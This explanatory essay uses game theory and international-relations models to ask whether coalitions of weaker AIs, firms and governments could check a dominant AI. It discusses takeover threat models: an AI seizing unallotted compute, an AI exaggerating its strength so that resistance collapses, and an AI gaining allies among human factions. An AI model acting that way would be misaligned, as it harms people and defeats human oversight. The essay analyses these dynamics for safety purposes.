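# Widening AI capability gaps and the closing window for coalitions that could check a dominant AI

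## Who would check a dominant AI, and what choices do they have?

One hope in AI safety is that, if several AI systems of unequal strength exist at the same time, the weaker ones, together with companies and governments, could keep the strongest in check. A group of weaker parties that acts together for this purpose is called a checking coalition. The strongest party, which the coalition acts against, is called the leader.

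Suppose that one AI system is well ahead of all others in planning, programming and persuasion, and has begun to take over computing power that nobody allotted to it. Four companies operate six weaker systems elsewhere, and three governments have some power over those companies or the data centers they use. Each party has to act before knowing what the others will do. One of the weaker AIs could report what it has seen the leading system do, or keep quiet. A developer could shut the leading system out of its networks or sign a contract with it. A government could seize servers or wait for a bigger government to do so. Small states facing a great power have much the same options, and international relations scholars have names for them.

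| Response | Meaning | Example from the case above |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing | Resisting the stronger party, by building up one's own strength or by allying with others against it | Two developers pool their hardware to train a system that can defend their networks |
| Bandwagoning | Siding with the stronger party, from fear or for a share of the gains | A small developer lends the leader its spare servers in return for protection |
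| Hedging | Keeping ties with rival leaders so as to put off the choice between them | A government buys services from the leader and from its closest rival, and commits to neither |
| Buck-passing | Leaving the cost of resistance to others while hoping to enjoy its success | Another government waits for its neighbours to raid the data centres |

These categories overlap in practice. A government waiting for its neighbours to act may well also be buying the leader's services. Christensen and Snyder's *Chain gangs and passed bucks* describes both buck-passing and its opposite, in which allies tie themselves together so closely that one member's fight drags in all the others.

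A coalition can no longer check a leader that has a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all others even if they unite. The leader in the case above would have one if it could disable the six weaker systems and the three governments' forces before any of them could strike back. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the phrase in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that whether a technology gives such an advantage depends on the holder's situation (one that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not do so today), and that dominating others may be much harder than threatening to destroy them. The blog post *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* proposes a test that is easier to apply. The holder has the advantage if it can stop everyone else from developing stronger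 technology than its own while it continues to develop, and if it might plausibly be willing to do so. A weapon can therefore be decisive for a terrorist group that would use it but not for a democracy that never would. The post's nearest historical parallel is the early Cold War, when only the United States had usable atomic weapons and some of its senior officers argued for a preventive strike, but Eisenhower balked at the number of deaths.

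### An AI, a company or a state

Who could resist a dominant party depends on what kind of party it is, but writers on this subject often say "the leader" or "whoever gets there first" without specifying.

The leader may be an AI acting for itself, with no human in command. Any human institution could then join the coalition, as could any AI whose goals differ from the leader's. Laws and contracts do little to constrain such a leader unless somebody can enforce them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) accepts that humans and AIs might reach a mutually beneficial agreement, but argues that such negotiation relies on a balance of power, and that strong imbalances between human groups have generally gone badly for the weaker one. It compares AI to an invasive species because developers design AI systems to do the things that people now do. *Superintelligence and the Triple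 Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a security dilemma in which humans worry that AI will gain the advantage, while the AI expects them to try to shut it down.

A company with the best AI is exposed because it needs land, electricity and chips, its staff can resign or talk, and it operates under some government's law. The most obvious check on it is therefore its own government. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* distinguishes between capabilities that keep their value when others know of them, such as nuclear weapons, and those that work only in secret. The first kind usually belongs to states. A company with a hidden drone swarm keeps its advantage only while its government doesn't know about it. But the government may choose to use the company's lead rather than end it, in which case the state would hold the lead.

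When the leader is a state, its rivals have armies and intelligence services, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect them to use these. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals respond to any state's aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI with preventive sabotage, ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Because they consider sabotage relatively easy, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the AI powers are already in this position. This is a form of balancing, but it does not strictly need an alliance, because a single capable rival could carry out the attack.

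The three cases can also turn into one another, sometimes without anyone noticing. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into camps, two of which largely agree on how fast and how far AI will develop. Holders of the "dominance doctrine" believe that the first actor to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability, will keep control of it and gain a decisive strategic advantage. Holders of the "extinction doctrine" believe that humans will lose control of it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes the same distinction, listing takeover by a misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with human interests) separately from takeover by the people who control the AI. A weaker government that bandwagons with a leading state has a treaty partner with known interests. If that state then loses control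 of its AI, the government has helped a dominant AI with which it never made any agreement.

### Capability and power

A capability gap is the difference in what two AI systems can do at a given moment. Lag is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current level. Power here means the ability to get one's way against opposition. It takes hardware, money, access and allies as well as capability, so neither gap nor lag measures it.

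*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* gives several reasons why a lead in AI capability may not easily turn into military dominance. Developing a new weapon may require physical experiments and large amounts of energy as well as intelligence. Armed forces may struggle to integrate the weapon with their existing systems, and it may not work properly when first used in the field. Even after a devastating attack, the victim may still be able to launch a few nuclear missiles. Secrets also leak, which spreads the advantage to others.

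*Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, opened a discussion of decisive strategic advantage. Participants considered the claim that a project with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that even this would leave the project with a modest fraction of world output (ten trillion dollars), and that a 1,000-fold rise would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He thought it significantly more likely that governments would confiscate a dominant firm's assets by force than that the firm would start taking the world's resources without serious repercussions. Another participant, diegocaleiro, considered the requirement too strong, because a project that gained control of the right small part of the economy,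 such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, would not need to outproduce anybody. Leading AI developers now have far more than a billion dollars to spend, so the multiple would be smaller today, but this does not resolve the disagreement about which resources count.

Of the sources of power, allies matter most directly to whether a coalition can check a dominant AI. The same discussion turned to the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires, which one reader offered as an example of decisive advantage because a few hundred men defeated millions, twice. Others objected that the Spanish had also taken leaders hostage and brought diseases to which they were immune, and that their forces were far larger than a few hundred because many local rebels joined them, wrongly expecting to keep a favoured position afterwards. Daniel Kokotajlo, another participant, did not think this weakened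 the example. He argued that an AI bent on taking over would also have local help, and that its rise might look from outside like a war between human factions, one of which it was advising. If he is right, a leader only needs enough power at the start to make others want to join it, even if it is not yet stronger than everyone else.

### The Leviathan

The idea that AIs could police one another predates today's systems. At a Stanford colloquium in 2007, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro suggested a large "ecology" of humans and intelligent agents under a common constitution, in which each member has an interest in stopping anyone who breaks the rules. He said humans would probably think too slowly to monitor AIs, but AIs could monitor each other. Sam Altman expressed a similar hope in OpenAI's early days. Elektor, an electronics magazine, quotes him as expecting that "many, many AIs,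 will work to stop the occasional bad actors". He thought this much more likely than a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else. His argument depends mostly on no such AI appearing, since he gives no reason in this remark to expect the many AIs to help if one does.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) expects competition between companies and between armed forces to favour selfish AI agents, meaning those that spread and gain influence with little regard for humans. He argues that giving each AI good goals would not be enough to counter this, because agents with different goals obstruct one another and even well-meaning agents can together produce a result that none of them wants. He therefore looks for an institutional solution, using the work of the anthropologist Christopher Boehm as a model. Among capuchin monkeys, the strongest male eats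 first and chooses his mates, but human groups can often prevent such dominance. Weapons reduce the advantage of physical strength and, more importantly, weaker members band together against anyone who tries to dominate them. Boehm calls this a reverse dominance hierarchy.

Hendrycks proposes that AIs, with help from humans, delegate some of their power to a collective in exchange for protection. The collective would act against selfish AIs and AIs directed by malicious people. He calls it an AI Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's name for a sovereign that people set up to escape a war of all against all. It would require technical infrastructure that lets AIs with different objectives cooperate transparently, and Hendrycks wants developers to build this early. The internet illustrates the risk of waiting, since its designers left security for later and decades of patches have not made up for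 it.

He acknowledges that a Leviathan works only as long as no single agent is stronger than all the rest combined, and that it would be useless against an agent that is. He takes this possibility seriously because power and resources often concentrate heavily at the top, and he cites the estimate that eight billionaires own as much as the poorest half of the world. He also says it is unclear what would serve as weapons if advanced AIs turn out to be robust and have few vulnerabilities.

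To illustrate the condition with invented numbers, suppose each of the six weaker systems in the opening case has a strength of 10, and that strengths add up. Against a leader of strength 35, any four are enough, so two can pass the buck without harm. Against a leader of 55, all six must join, and at 65 no coalition suffices. A system that changes sides counts twice, because the coalition loses its strength and the leader gains it. Six systems outweigh a leader of 45 by 60 to 45, but if one of them bandwagons, the leader is ahead by 55 to 50. "The rest combined" is therefore a generous limit, because it assumes that everyone joins and that nothing is lost in working together.

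AIs that can combine against a selfish AI can also combine against humans, which Hendrycks says would be catastrophic. To prevent this, he wants the Leviathan to depend on people in some way. He concedes that people have little to offer advanced AIs and that evolutionary pressure would work against any dependence designers impose. He still finds it plausible that a group of AIs with differing goals would be less risky than one very powerful AI.

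### Ten per cent of the superintelligences

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reach a similar preference with a different argument, in a draft paper that compares a future with one surviving superintelligence to a future with many. They suppose that each new AI has a ten per cent chance of being aligned, meaning that its values match humanity's. If one superintelligence defeats all others, there is a ten per cent chance that it is aligned. If a large population survives, the law of large numbers implies that about ten per cent of its members will be aligned. They think humanity is better off with a minority of advocates it can count on than with a one-in-ten chance of a friendly ruler. They add that even if most of the superintelligences are misaligned, humans might keep some influence as members of a coalition, as small states do in multilateral alliances.

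The argument depends on the draws being independent. With twenty independent systems, each with a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. But developers who use similar training methods may well make the same mistakes, and then every system could be misaligned. An aligned tenth of the systems may also hold less than a tenth of the power. If the strongest system is misaligned and outweighs all the others, the aligned minority cannot restrain it, as with Hendrycks's useless Leviathan. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that even an AI that starts out aligned may not stay aligned if it has to compete with powerful misaligned systems.

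Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that having many superintelligences carries a different danger. A long, inconclusive conflict between them could destroy humanity as a "civilian casualty", even if many of them wish it well. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that if such a conflict is likely enough, gambling on a single superintelligence might be safer. They favour many superintelligences only tentatively, and most of the draft concerns which outcome is more likely, given how far the second AI lags behind the first and how long attack and defence take.

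A coalition to check a dominant AI needs rivals that are still strong enough to matter. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that a misaligned superintelligence and a vast disparity in strength are not enough to guarantee catastrophe. Its scenarios run from the most constrained AI to the least. Humans can impose credible sanctions on the AI in the first. In the next, it is too powerful to sanction but must compete with rivals for what humans produce, and after that it has no rivals. Between these stages, weaker AIs, companies and governments still have choices to make, but a larger lead gives each of them more reason to fear the leader and less reason to expect that resistance will work.

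## Why does siding with the leader start to pay as its lead grows?

Scholars of international relations have argued both that a strong leader's threat provokes opposition and that resisting such a leader can be futile. Schweller's *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994) quotes Kenneth Waltz, who held that states usually balance, as writing that an excessive accumulation of power "elicits the opposition of others". Güner's *An Evolutionary Game Analysis of Balancing and Bandwagoning in Unipolar Systems* points out that even a global alliance cannot balance a superpower whose resources exceed everyone else's combined. Both arguments can be right, depending on the size of the lead. A small model shows how large the lead must be before the futility of resisting outweighs the threat. Its numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured the corresponding quantities for a struggle between AI systems.

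### The odds of winning

Economists who study conflict use a contest success function, a formula that turns the strengths of two sides into each side's chance of winning. The most common version goes back to the economist Gordon Tullock. If a coalition has a combined strength of K and the leader has a strength of L, the coalition wins with probability

p = Kᵃ / (Kᵃ + Lᵃ)

The exponent a is the decisiveness of the contest. The higher it is, the more likely the stronger side is to win. Equal sides each win half the time whatever the value of a. A leader twice as strong as the coalition wins two times in three if a is 1, four times in five if a is 2, and sixteen times in seventeen if a is 4. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, notes that as the exponent grows without limit, the formula approaches the Lanchester equations of military combat, in which the larger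 force is certain to win.

A coalition's chance of winning depends only on the ratio of its strength to the leader's, so a coalition with strength 4 has the same chance against a leader with strength 8 as a coalition with strength 40 has against a leader with strength 80. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) calls a contest "rich-rewarding" if the exponent is above 1 and "poor-rewarding" if it is below 1. In a rich-rewarding contest, a side with a third of the total strength wins less than a third of the time.

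Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya report that economists apply such functions to contests ranging from tournaments to armed conflict, and that the family containing Tullock's formula can be derived in four ways, including from axioms and from random shocks to each side's performance. This makes the formula a reasonable first approximation, but the derivations don't determine the value of *a* in any particular struggle. Polborn and Polborn (2025), in *Power Consolidation*, apply the formula to power struggles within juntas and add up the strengths of allies. The example below also adds allies' strengths.

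### When resistance stops paying

Suppose that a party that resists receives V if the coalition wins and nothing if it loses, while a party that gives in receives b in either case. V is the value of staying independent and b is what life under the leader is worth, so V is larger than b. Resisting is worth V × p on average. It pays as long as this exceeds b, or in other words as long as the chance of winning is above b/V. At the point of indifference,

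V × Kᵃ / (Kᵃ + Lᵃ) = b

Solving for L gives the break-even strength, above which resisting no longer pays even if every other weaker party resists too:

L\* = K × ((V − b) / b)^(1/a)

Suppose four weaker parties each have a strength of 1, with V = 10, b = 3 and a = 2. A 30 per cent chance of winning is then enough to justify resistance. If all four resist, they break even when the leader's strength is 4 × √(7/3), or about 6.1. A party resisting alone breaks even when the leader's strength is about 1.5.

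| Parties resisting | Resistance pays up to a leader's strength of | Chance of beating a leader of strength 5 | Average payoff to each resister |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 4% | 0.4 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 14% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 4.6 | 26% | 2.6 |
| 4 | 6.1 | 39% | 3.9 |

Hendrycks's condition for an AI Leviathan was that no single agent should be stronger than all the rest combined, which here would put the limit at 4. The four parties have reason to fight even a leader 50 per cent stronger than all of them combined, because a 30 per cent chance of winning 10 is worth as much as a certain 3. As decisiveness rises, the break-even strength falls towards 4. Hendrycks's limit is therefore right if the stronger side always wins, but too strict if the weaker side sometimes wins and has little to lose.

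### Two self-fulfilling outcomes

Against a leader of strength 5, a party that expects the other three to resist should join them, since resisting together is worth 3.9 to it and giving in is worth 3. If it expects the others to give in, it should do the same, because resisting alone is worth only 0.4. Either expectation is self-fulfilling if all four parties share it. For any leader with a strength between 1.5 and 6.1, the outcome likewise depends on what the parties expect of one another, so it could switch without any change in the leader. Every party resists a weaker leader regardless of what the others do, and none resists a stronger one.

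*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) reaches a similar result for a military alliance whose strongest member presses a weaker one for territory. The other members can enforce the rules if enough of them take part, but below a critical mass defection spreads. In the four-party example, the critical mass grows with the leader's strength. Resistance is worthwhile with two resisters against a leader of strength 2, but requires three against a leader of strength 4 and all four against a leader of strength 5. A full coalition can therefore survive one desertion at strength 4 but none at strength 5, even though its members would still gain by holding together.

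*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds the same structure in a race between two states to build superintelligence. For some combinations of capability gap and expected catastrophe, both states would rather pause than race, but each fears pausing alone. The paper calls this a trust game, and resolving it requires coordination rather than a change in what either state wants.

So far, parties that give in have stood aside. Suppose they instead add their strength to the leader's. A lone resister then faces the leader plus three others. Even if the leader had no strength, the resister would have only a 1 in 10 chance of winning, for an average payoff of 1, so a lone resister never gains. "All give in" is now self-fulfilling against any leader, even a very weak one. "All resist" still works against a leader with a strength of up to 6.1, because nobody has changed sides. Three resisters can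 now hold out only against a leader with a strength of up to 3.6, down from 4.6.

*What Makes a World War?* (Ruggiero 2023) models countries' decisions to join wars, using data on international disputes between 1816 and 2014. In the model, each country is unsure who else will join and hence how likely its side is to win. The paper finds that as power becomes more unequal, countries on the stronger side become more willing to fight. Ruggiero used alliances and rivalries to decide which side a country that stayed out would have joined, so this finding applies to the stronger side's likely partners and doesn't show that its opponents change sides.

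A coalition can sometimes escape the bad outcome by moving in sequence. Suppose the four parties decide one after another, and each choice is public and irreversible. Against a leader of strength 5, the last party will resist if the other three have. The third can work this out, so it will resist if the first two have. The second reasons the same way, so the first can safely start the resistance. This works against leaders up to the break-even strength of 6.1, but above 4.6 it fails if any one party makes a mistake or has different interests from those assumed.

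Polborn and Polborn find that one party can draw another into a fight it would rather avoid. In their model of three rivals, the weakest may prefer peace to an alliance with the middle one. But if the middle one attacks the strongest, the weakest may join in, since it would otherwise probably have to face the strongest alone later. This happens when decisiveness is high.

Parties can collectively end up siding with or against the leader without calculating any of this. In Güner's model, states make mistakes and slowly copy whichever policy has added most to other states' resources. States that bandwagon with the superpower receive protection and technology from it but lose some freedom of action and may have to help pay for its interventions. Those that balance against it rely on their own resources. States with the same characteristics all end up on the same side, and in some cases which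 side depends on how many were balancing at the start. They can end up aligned with a malign superpower or opposed to a benign one.

### More threat, less hope

The break-even strength depends on how decisive the contest is and on how the leader treats those who give in. The table varies one of these at a time and leaves the rest of the example unchanged.

| Change to the example | One party alone resists up to | All four resist up to |
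|---|---|---|
| None (a = 2, b = 3) | 1.5 | 6.1 |
| Less decisive contest (a = 1) | 2.3 | 9.3 |
| More decisive contest (a = 4) | 1.2 | 4.9 |
| Harsher leader (b = 1) | 3.0 | 12.0 |
| More generous leader (b = 5) | 1.0 | 4.0 |

A more decisive contest discourages resistance here because the coalition is the underdog. The effect reverses if the leader is generous enough. With b at 6, the parties fight only when their odds are better than even. They are then the stronger side, so a more decisive contest helps them, and the break-even strength rises from 2.7 at a = 1 to 3.6 at a = 4.

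A leader can end resistance by offering the other parties more than they expect to gain by resisting. Suppose a leader of strength 5 faces four determined resisters, who each expect 3.9 if they resist. An offer of 3 gives them reason to resist, but the leader can dissolve the coalition by raising it to 4. This assumes that the parties believe the offer, and a leader that has won may have no reason to honour it.

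But harshness towards everyone has a different effect from harshness towards only those who resist. Suppose that a party on the losing side is punished and gets −5 instead of 0. All four then stop resisting when the leader's strength reaches 3.7, which is still below their own combined strength. A leader would be most effective at preventing coalitions if it were mild to those who submit and severe to those who fight. If a leader becomes more dangerous as it grows, the effect on the coalition depends on whether those who submit or those who fight are in more danger.

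The calculations so far have kept b fixed while L grew, to isolate the effect of the coalition's falling chance of winning. But a leader with a larger lead can also take more from those who submit, so b would probably fall too. A larger lead strengthens the case for resistance only if b falls by a greater percentage than the coalition's chance of winning, which drops by about a × (1 − p) per cent for every 1 per cent that the leader gains in strength. With a at 2 and a 30 per cent chance of winning, this drop is 1.4 per cent.

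Both effects appear if b, the value left to those who submit, is 12 divided by the leader's strength. A leader of strength 4 then leaves them with 3, as in the original example, a leader of 6 with 2 and a leader of 12 with 1. If all four parties would again act together, they have no reason to fight up to a strength of about 1.3, because by giving in they lose less than a tenth of what independence is worth. Between 1.3 and 12, the threat of being left with so little makes resisting the better choice. At 8, for example, resisting is worth 2 and giving in 1.5. Above 12, the chance of beating the leader is so small that giving in is better. At 16, giving in is worth only 0.75, but resisting is worth even less, about 0.6.

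Hirshleifer found a similar rise and fall in a model of a contest in which two sides choose how much effort to commit and one values the prize more. As the side that values it more commits more effort, the other at first raises its own, but at a critical point it gives up and commits nothing. In his numerical example, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The first side commits about 66 units of effort and the second commits none, yet the second still keeps nearly 7 per cent of the prize.

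If those who submit expect to lose everything, this remainder, b, is zero and there is no break-even strength, because any chance of winning is better than none. But if b never falls below some positive amount, however small, a large enough lead will always make giving in the better choice. Hirshleifer thinks it can make sense to surrender even to an opponent that nothing will appease, since finding and extracting all the spoils takes a victor effort and resources.

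*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* gives reasons to expect such a remainder from a misaligned superintelligence. If it has rivals, people can flee to one of them, so taking too much now lowers what it can take later. If it has no rivals but is patient, it has an "encompassing interest" in what people produce and will leave them enough to keep producing. People can also threaten to produce only what they need to survive. Because the superintelligence can't steal goods that don't exist yet, this threat gives it a reason to pay in advance. The worst outcome occurs only if the superintelligence is short-sighted and people can neither punish it nor leave.

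The paper presents this as an optimistic result, and it is one for those who end up under such a system. But it is bad for a checking coalition, because a party that expects to keep something will stop resisting once the lead reaches a certain size, whereas one that expects to die has no reason to stop. The argument also requires people to produce something the superintelligence wants and can't get more easily without them. Hendrycks doubted this when he conceded that people have little to offer advanced AIs. If he is right, the remainder might be close to zero, and parties that gave in because they expected to keep something would have made a terrible mistake. Their choice depends on the b they expect, which may be very different from the b they get.

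### Doubts about the leader's strength

The two self-fulfilling outcomes depend on the unrealistic assumption that every party knows exactly how strong the leader is and knows that the others know it too. In practice, each party would have its own estimate, based on its own tests and contacts. The theory of global games, which Carlsson and van Damme introduced in 1993, studies coordination under this kind of private uncertainty. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) explains the theory with an example about investment.

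Two players each decide whether to invest. Not investing yields 0. Investing yields θ if the other player invests and θ − 1 if the other does not, where θ measures how good the conditions are. If both players know θ, they both invest when it is above 1 and both stay out when it is below 0. When θ is between 0 and 1, each player wants to do what the other does, so there are two possible outcomes, as with the four parties.

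Now suppose each player sees θ with its own small error. A player whose reading is below 0 stays out. One whose reading is just above 0 also stays out, because there is a roughly even chance that the other's reading is below 0. A player with a slightly higher reading must then expect the other to stay out, so it stays out too, and so on upwards. The same reasoning works downwards from 1, above which a player invests whatever the other does. The two chains of reasoning meet at ½, so each player invests if its reading is above ½ and stays out if it is below, however small the errors are.

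Both players would gain from investing together whenever θ is above 0, but when θ is between 0 and ½, neither invests because each fears that the other will hold back.

Morris and Shin show that with more players, the same answer follows from a rule. Each player estimates the state of the world, assumes that the share of other players who will act is equally likely to be anything from none to all, and makes the best choice on that assumption. The rule works because a player at the tipping point can't tell whether its estimate is high or low compared with everyone else's.

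Under this rule, each of the four parties treats zero, one, two and three fellow resisters as equally likely. Averaged over these cases, the chance of winning falls to 30 per cent when the leader's strength reaches about 3.8, so resistance collapses there instead of at 6.1. At that point the four parties together are still slightly stronger than the leader. If all four resisted, they would have a 53 per cent chance of winning and an average payoff of 5.3 each, but they settle for 3 because none can rely on the others to resist. With the harsher leader from the table, resistance collapses at about 8 instead of 12, and with the more generous one at about 2.3 instead of 4.

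The theory yields a single outcome only under certain conditions. One is that some leaders must be so weak that each party would resist them even if no one else did, and others so strong that no party would resist at all. The original example meets this condition, but it no longer does if those who give in add their strength to the leader, because then no leader is weak enough for a lone resister to gain. In that case resistance collapses by about 2.9 at the latest, and the theory can't rule out that everyone gives in to a much weaker leader.

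Some evidence suggests that people behave as the theory predicts. Harrison's *Global Games with Strategic Substitutes* describes the theory's experimental support as strong. Economists have also begun to fit such models to political events. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026) builds a statistical model of coups from the textbook case, in which citizens decide at the same moment whether to join an attempt to overthrow their government. The paper estimates, rather than assumes, how well informed the participants are about the regime's strength. This work doesn't establish whether AI systems would behave in the same way.

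Public information can undo the result. Morris and Shin explain that a public announcement may have an effect out of proportion to its content, because everyone who hears it learns what the others have heard. *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* observes that coordination often produces public information, for instance through market prices. As private knowledge becomes more accurate, prices do too, which may again allow two self-fulfilling outcomes. For AI systems, a widely reported test or a failed attack could have the same effect as a market price. It could give the weaker parties a common point at which to start resisting, though it would not guarantee that they do.

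The leading AI can exploit this as well. *Public Communication in Regime Change games* (2025) studies a regime and an opposition leader who compete through messages that citizens take at face value. It also discusses earlier work by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, in which a revolutionary vanguard uses small-scale violence to signal that the regime is vulnerable. The vanguard wants the regime to look weak, and the leading AI would want to look stronger than it is, because either impression could push the coalition past its tipping point without changing the real balance of strength.

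The weaker parties could also tell one another what they have observed. In the investment example, Morris and Shin find that honest exchange can lead to the best outcome if a player that stays out gains nothing from the other's investment. If it does gain, it has a reason to encourage the other to invest even when it does not plan to invest itself, so the players can no longer rely on each other's reports. The four parties are in the first situation, because a party that gives in receives b whatever the others do. That would change if a party that gave in also benefited from the others' victory.

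### The assumptions that carry the result

The four parties can give in, in large part because they receive the fixed payoff b from outside the contest, and also because the leader's strength doesn't shrink when they do. Hirshleifer shows that with Tullock's formula and no such payoff, one-sided surrender can't be a stable outcome when both sides choose how much effort to commit. If one side committed nothing, the other would cut its own effort to almost nothing, and the first would then have reason to fight again.

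The result also depends on the assumption that the parties' strengths add up. If poor coordination meant that four parties fought with the strength of three, their break-even strength would be 4.6. The example also assumes that the parties are equally strong. If one party had a strength of 2 and two others had 1 each, the total would still be 4, but the departure of the large one would halve the break-even strength to 3.1. The largest party's choice would then matter more to the others than the number of parties resisting.

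The choice of formula matters most if all sides are growing. Hirshleifer proposes an alternative in which the odds depend on the difference between the two strengths:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(c × (L − K)))

Here c determines how sharply the odds respond to a given difference. He thinks Tullock's ratio formula suits a fight on an open battlefield with full information, and the difference formula suits one with refuges, imperfect information and a victor who grows tired or distracted. With c at 0.4, all four parties still resist up to about 6.1, but a party on its own now resists up to 3.1 instead of 1.5, so beliefs decide the outcome over a narrower range.

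Both formulas give a coalition of strength 4 about a 31 per cent chance against a leader of strength 6. If every party then becomes ten times as strong, the coalition's chance is still 31 per cent under the ratio formula but falls to about 0.03 per cent under the difference formula. A leader that grows only as fast as its rivals could therefore become almost impossible to challenge if the difference formula holds, whereas a coalition would remain viable indefinitely under the ratio formula. Which formula better describes AI systems depends on how capability turns into power, and no one has established that.

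## Can weaker parties trust each other, or the leader's promises?

The break-even calculation assumed that parties who agree to resist will follow through, and that a leader will keep its promises to those who give in. Either assumption can fail because of a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides want now fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it. Resistance may fail if the weaker parties can't trust one another, even when they are strong enough to win together. If they can't trust the leader, giving in is worth less than it seems, which makes resistance more attractive.

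### Leaving the fight to others

The four parties again have a strength of 1 each, against a leader of strength 4. Independence is worth 10, life under the leader is worth 3, and decisiveness is 2. So far, a party that gave in received 3 whether or not the leader won. But a government that sat out a fight against a dominant AI would usually be free too if the others won, so in this version a bystander gets 10 if the coalition wins and 3 if it loses.

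If all four resist, they have an even chance of winning, worth 5.0 to each. If one stands aside, the other three win with probability 9/(9 + 16), or 36 per cent. The bystander then expects 0.36 × 10 + 0.64 × 3, or about 5.5, so it is better off letting the others fight. But each of the other three can reason the same way.

| Other parties resisting | Payoff from joining them | Payoff from standing aside |
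|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 3.0 |

Each party does better by standing aside in every row, so all four stand aside and get 3 each, although fighting together would have given them 5 each. Confidence in the others was enough to hold the coalition together when bystanders gained nothing from a victory, but it doesn't help here. The full coalition now holds only if the leader's strength is at most about 2.7, down from 6.1.

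The number of parties matters as well as their total strength. If two parties with a strength of 2 each face the same leader, a bystander expects 4.4, which is less than the 5.0 it gets by fighting, so the pair can hold together. If eight parties have a strength of 0.5 each, a bystander expects 6.0. The more thinly strength is spread, the less any one party affects the outcome, and the more tempted it is to leave the fighting to the others. A world with many small AI developers could therefore be worse at checking a leader than one with two or three large ones, even with the same total hardware.

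A coalition can counter this by withholding some of the benefits of victory from bystanders. Against a leader of strength 4, withholding about 1.5 of the 10 from anyone who did not fight would be enough, for instance by sharing captured data centres only among those who did. But the largest benefit of defeating a dominant AI would probably be freedom from its domination, which nobody can withhold from a neighbour. The leader's own harshness may also help hold the coalition together. If life under the leader is worth only 1, waiting for others to win becomes riskier, and the full coalition holds against a leader of strength up to about 7.3.

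Weaker parties may also fail to act together even when each is willing to do its part. Kaire (2024), in *Can't coalesce, can't constrain*, argues that conflicting interests can keep seemingly powerful members of an authoritarian regime from agreeing on when or how to challenge the dictator. Among the six AIs and three governments, one government might want to seize servers at once, while a developer with customers on those servers would rather spend a month closing security holes.

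### After the leader falls

A weaker party may not join a coalition against the leader because it fears its allies more. The economists Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin modelled this in a junta. In their model, the larger side always wins and strips the losers of all power, and nobody can make a binding promise to spare a partner later. Polborn and Polborn illustrate their argument with four members whose powers are 20, 11, 7 and 3.

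The three weaker members, with power 11, 7 and 3, have 21 between them, so together they could remove the strongest, which has 20. The member with 11 would then outweigh the other two by 11 to 10 and remove them next. Those two expect this, so they refuse to join. None of the weaker members wants to help the strongest against another either, because once any one of the three is gone, the strongest outweighs the remaining two. All four stay where they are, and the strongest keeps nearly half of the power even though a coalition exists that would certainly beat it. This case meets Hendrycks's condition for an AI Leviathan, that no single agent outweighs the rest combined, but the weaker members still do not act together against the strongest.

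The model assumes that each member's power stays fixed. If the strongest member could grow from 20 to 22, it would no longer need anyone's consent and could remove the other three at once. The members with 7 and 3 would then lose either way, to the member with 11 if they act early and to the leader if they wait.

Inequality among its members blocks the coalition. If the member with 11 units of power gives one to the member with 3, the three have 10, 7 and 4. They still add up to 21, but the largest no longer outweighs the other two. In this model, three members of unequal power are at peace as long as none outweighs the other two, since the weaker partner in any attack would be the next victim, so the coalition can form. Destroying power would work less well. Polborn and Polborn mention an extension by Fan in which members can destroy some of their own power to make an alliance credible.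 But the member with 11 would have to fall below 10 to reassure its partners, which would leave the three with less than 20 between them. A developer with most of a coalition's spare hardware might do better to give some of it to the smallest member.

### When the larger side can lose

Polborn and Polborn use Tullock's formula for each side's chance of winning a fight, instead of assuming that the larger side always wins. They study three players who can attack alone or in pairs. In peace, each player receives a share of the prize equal to its share of the power. When the formula's decisiveness parameter is above 1, two survivors never stay at peace, because the stronger one's chance of winning a fight is greater than its peaceful share. The partners in every successful pair therefore end up fighting each other, and both know this from the start. Some pairs form anyway, because under this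 formula the weaker partner has some chance of winning the second fight too.

Suppose three players hold 28, 32 and 40 per cent of the power and the prize is worth 100, so the weakest player gets 28 in peace. The weakest considers uniting with the middle player against the strongest.

| Decisiveness | Chance that the two weaker players win | Weakest player's chance against its partner afterwards | Weakest player's expected payoff |
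|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69% | 43% | 30 |
| 4 | 84% | 37% | 31 |
| 8 | 96% | 26% | 25 |

With decisiveness at 2 or 4, the weakest player gains from the alliance. At 8, the first fight is almost safe, but the weakest player would lose the second three times in four, so it prefers peace. Polborn and Polborn prove that the middle player always gains from such an alliance if the two weaker players together outweigh the strongest, so the weakest player decides whether the alliance forms. The weakest player is most willing to join when the two allies are nearly equal, and is no longer willing once decisiveness is high enough.

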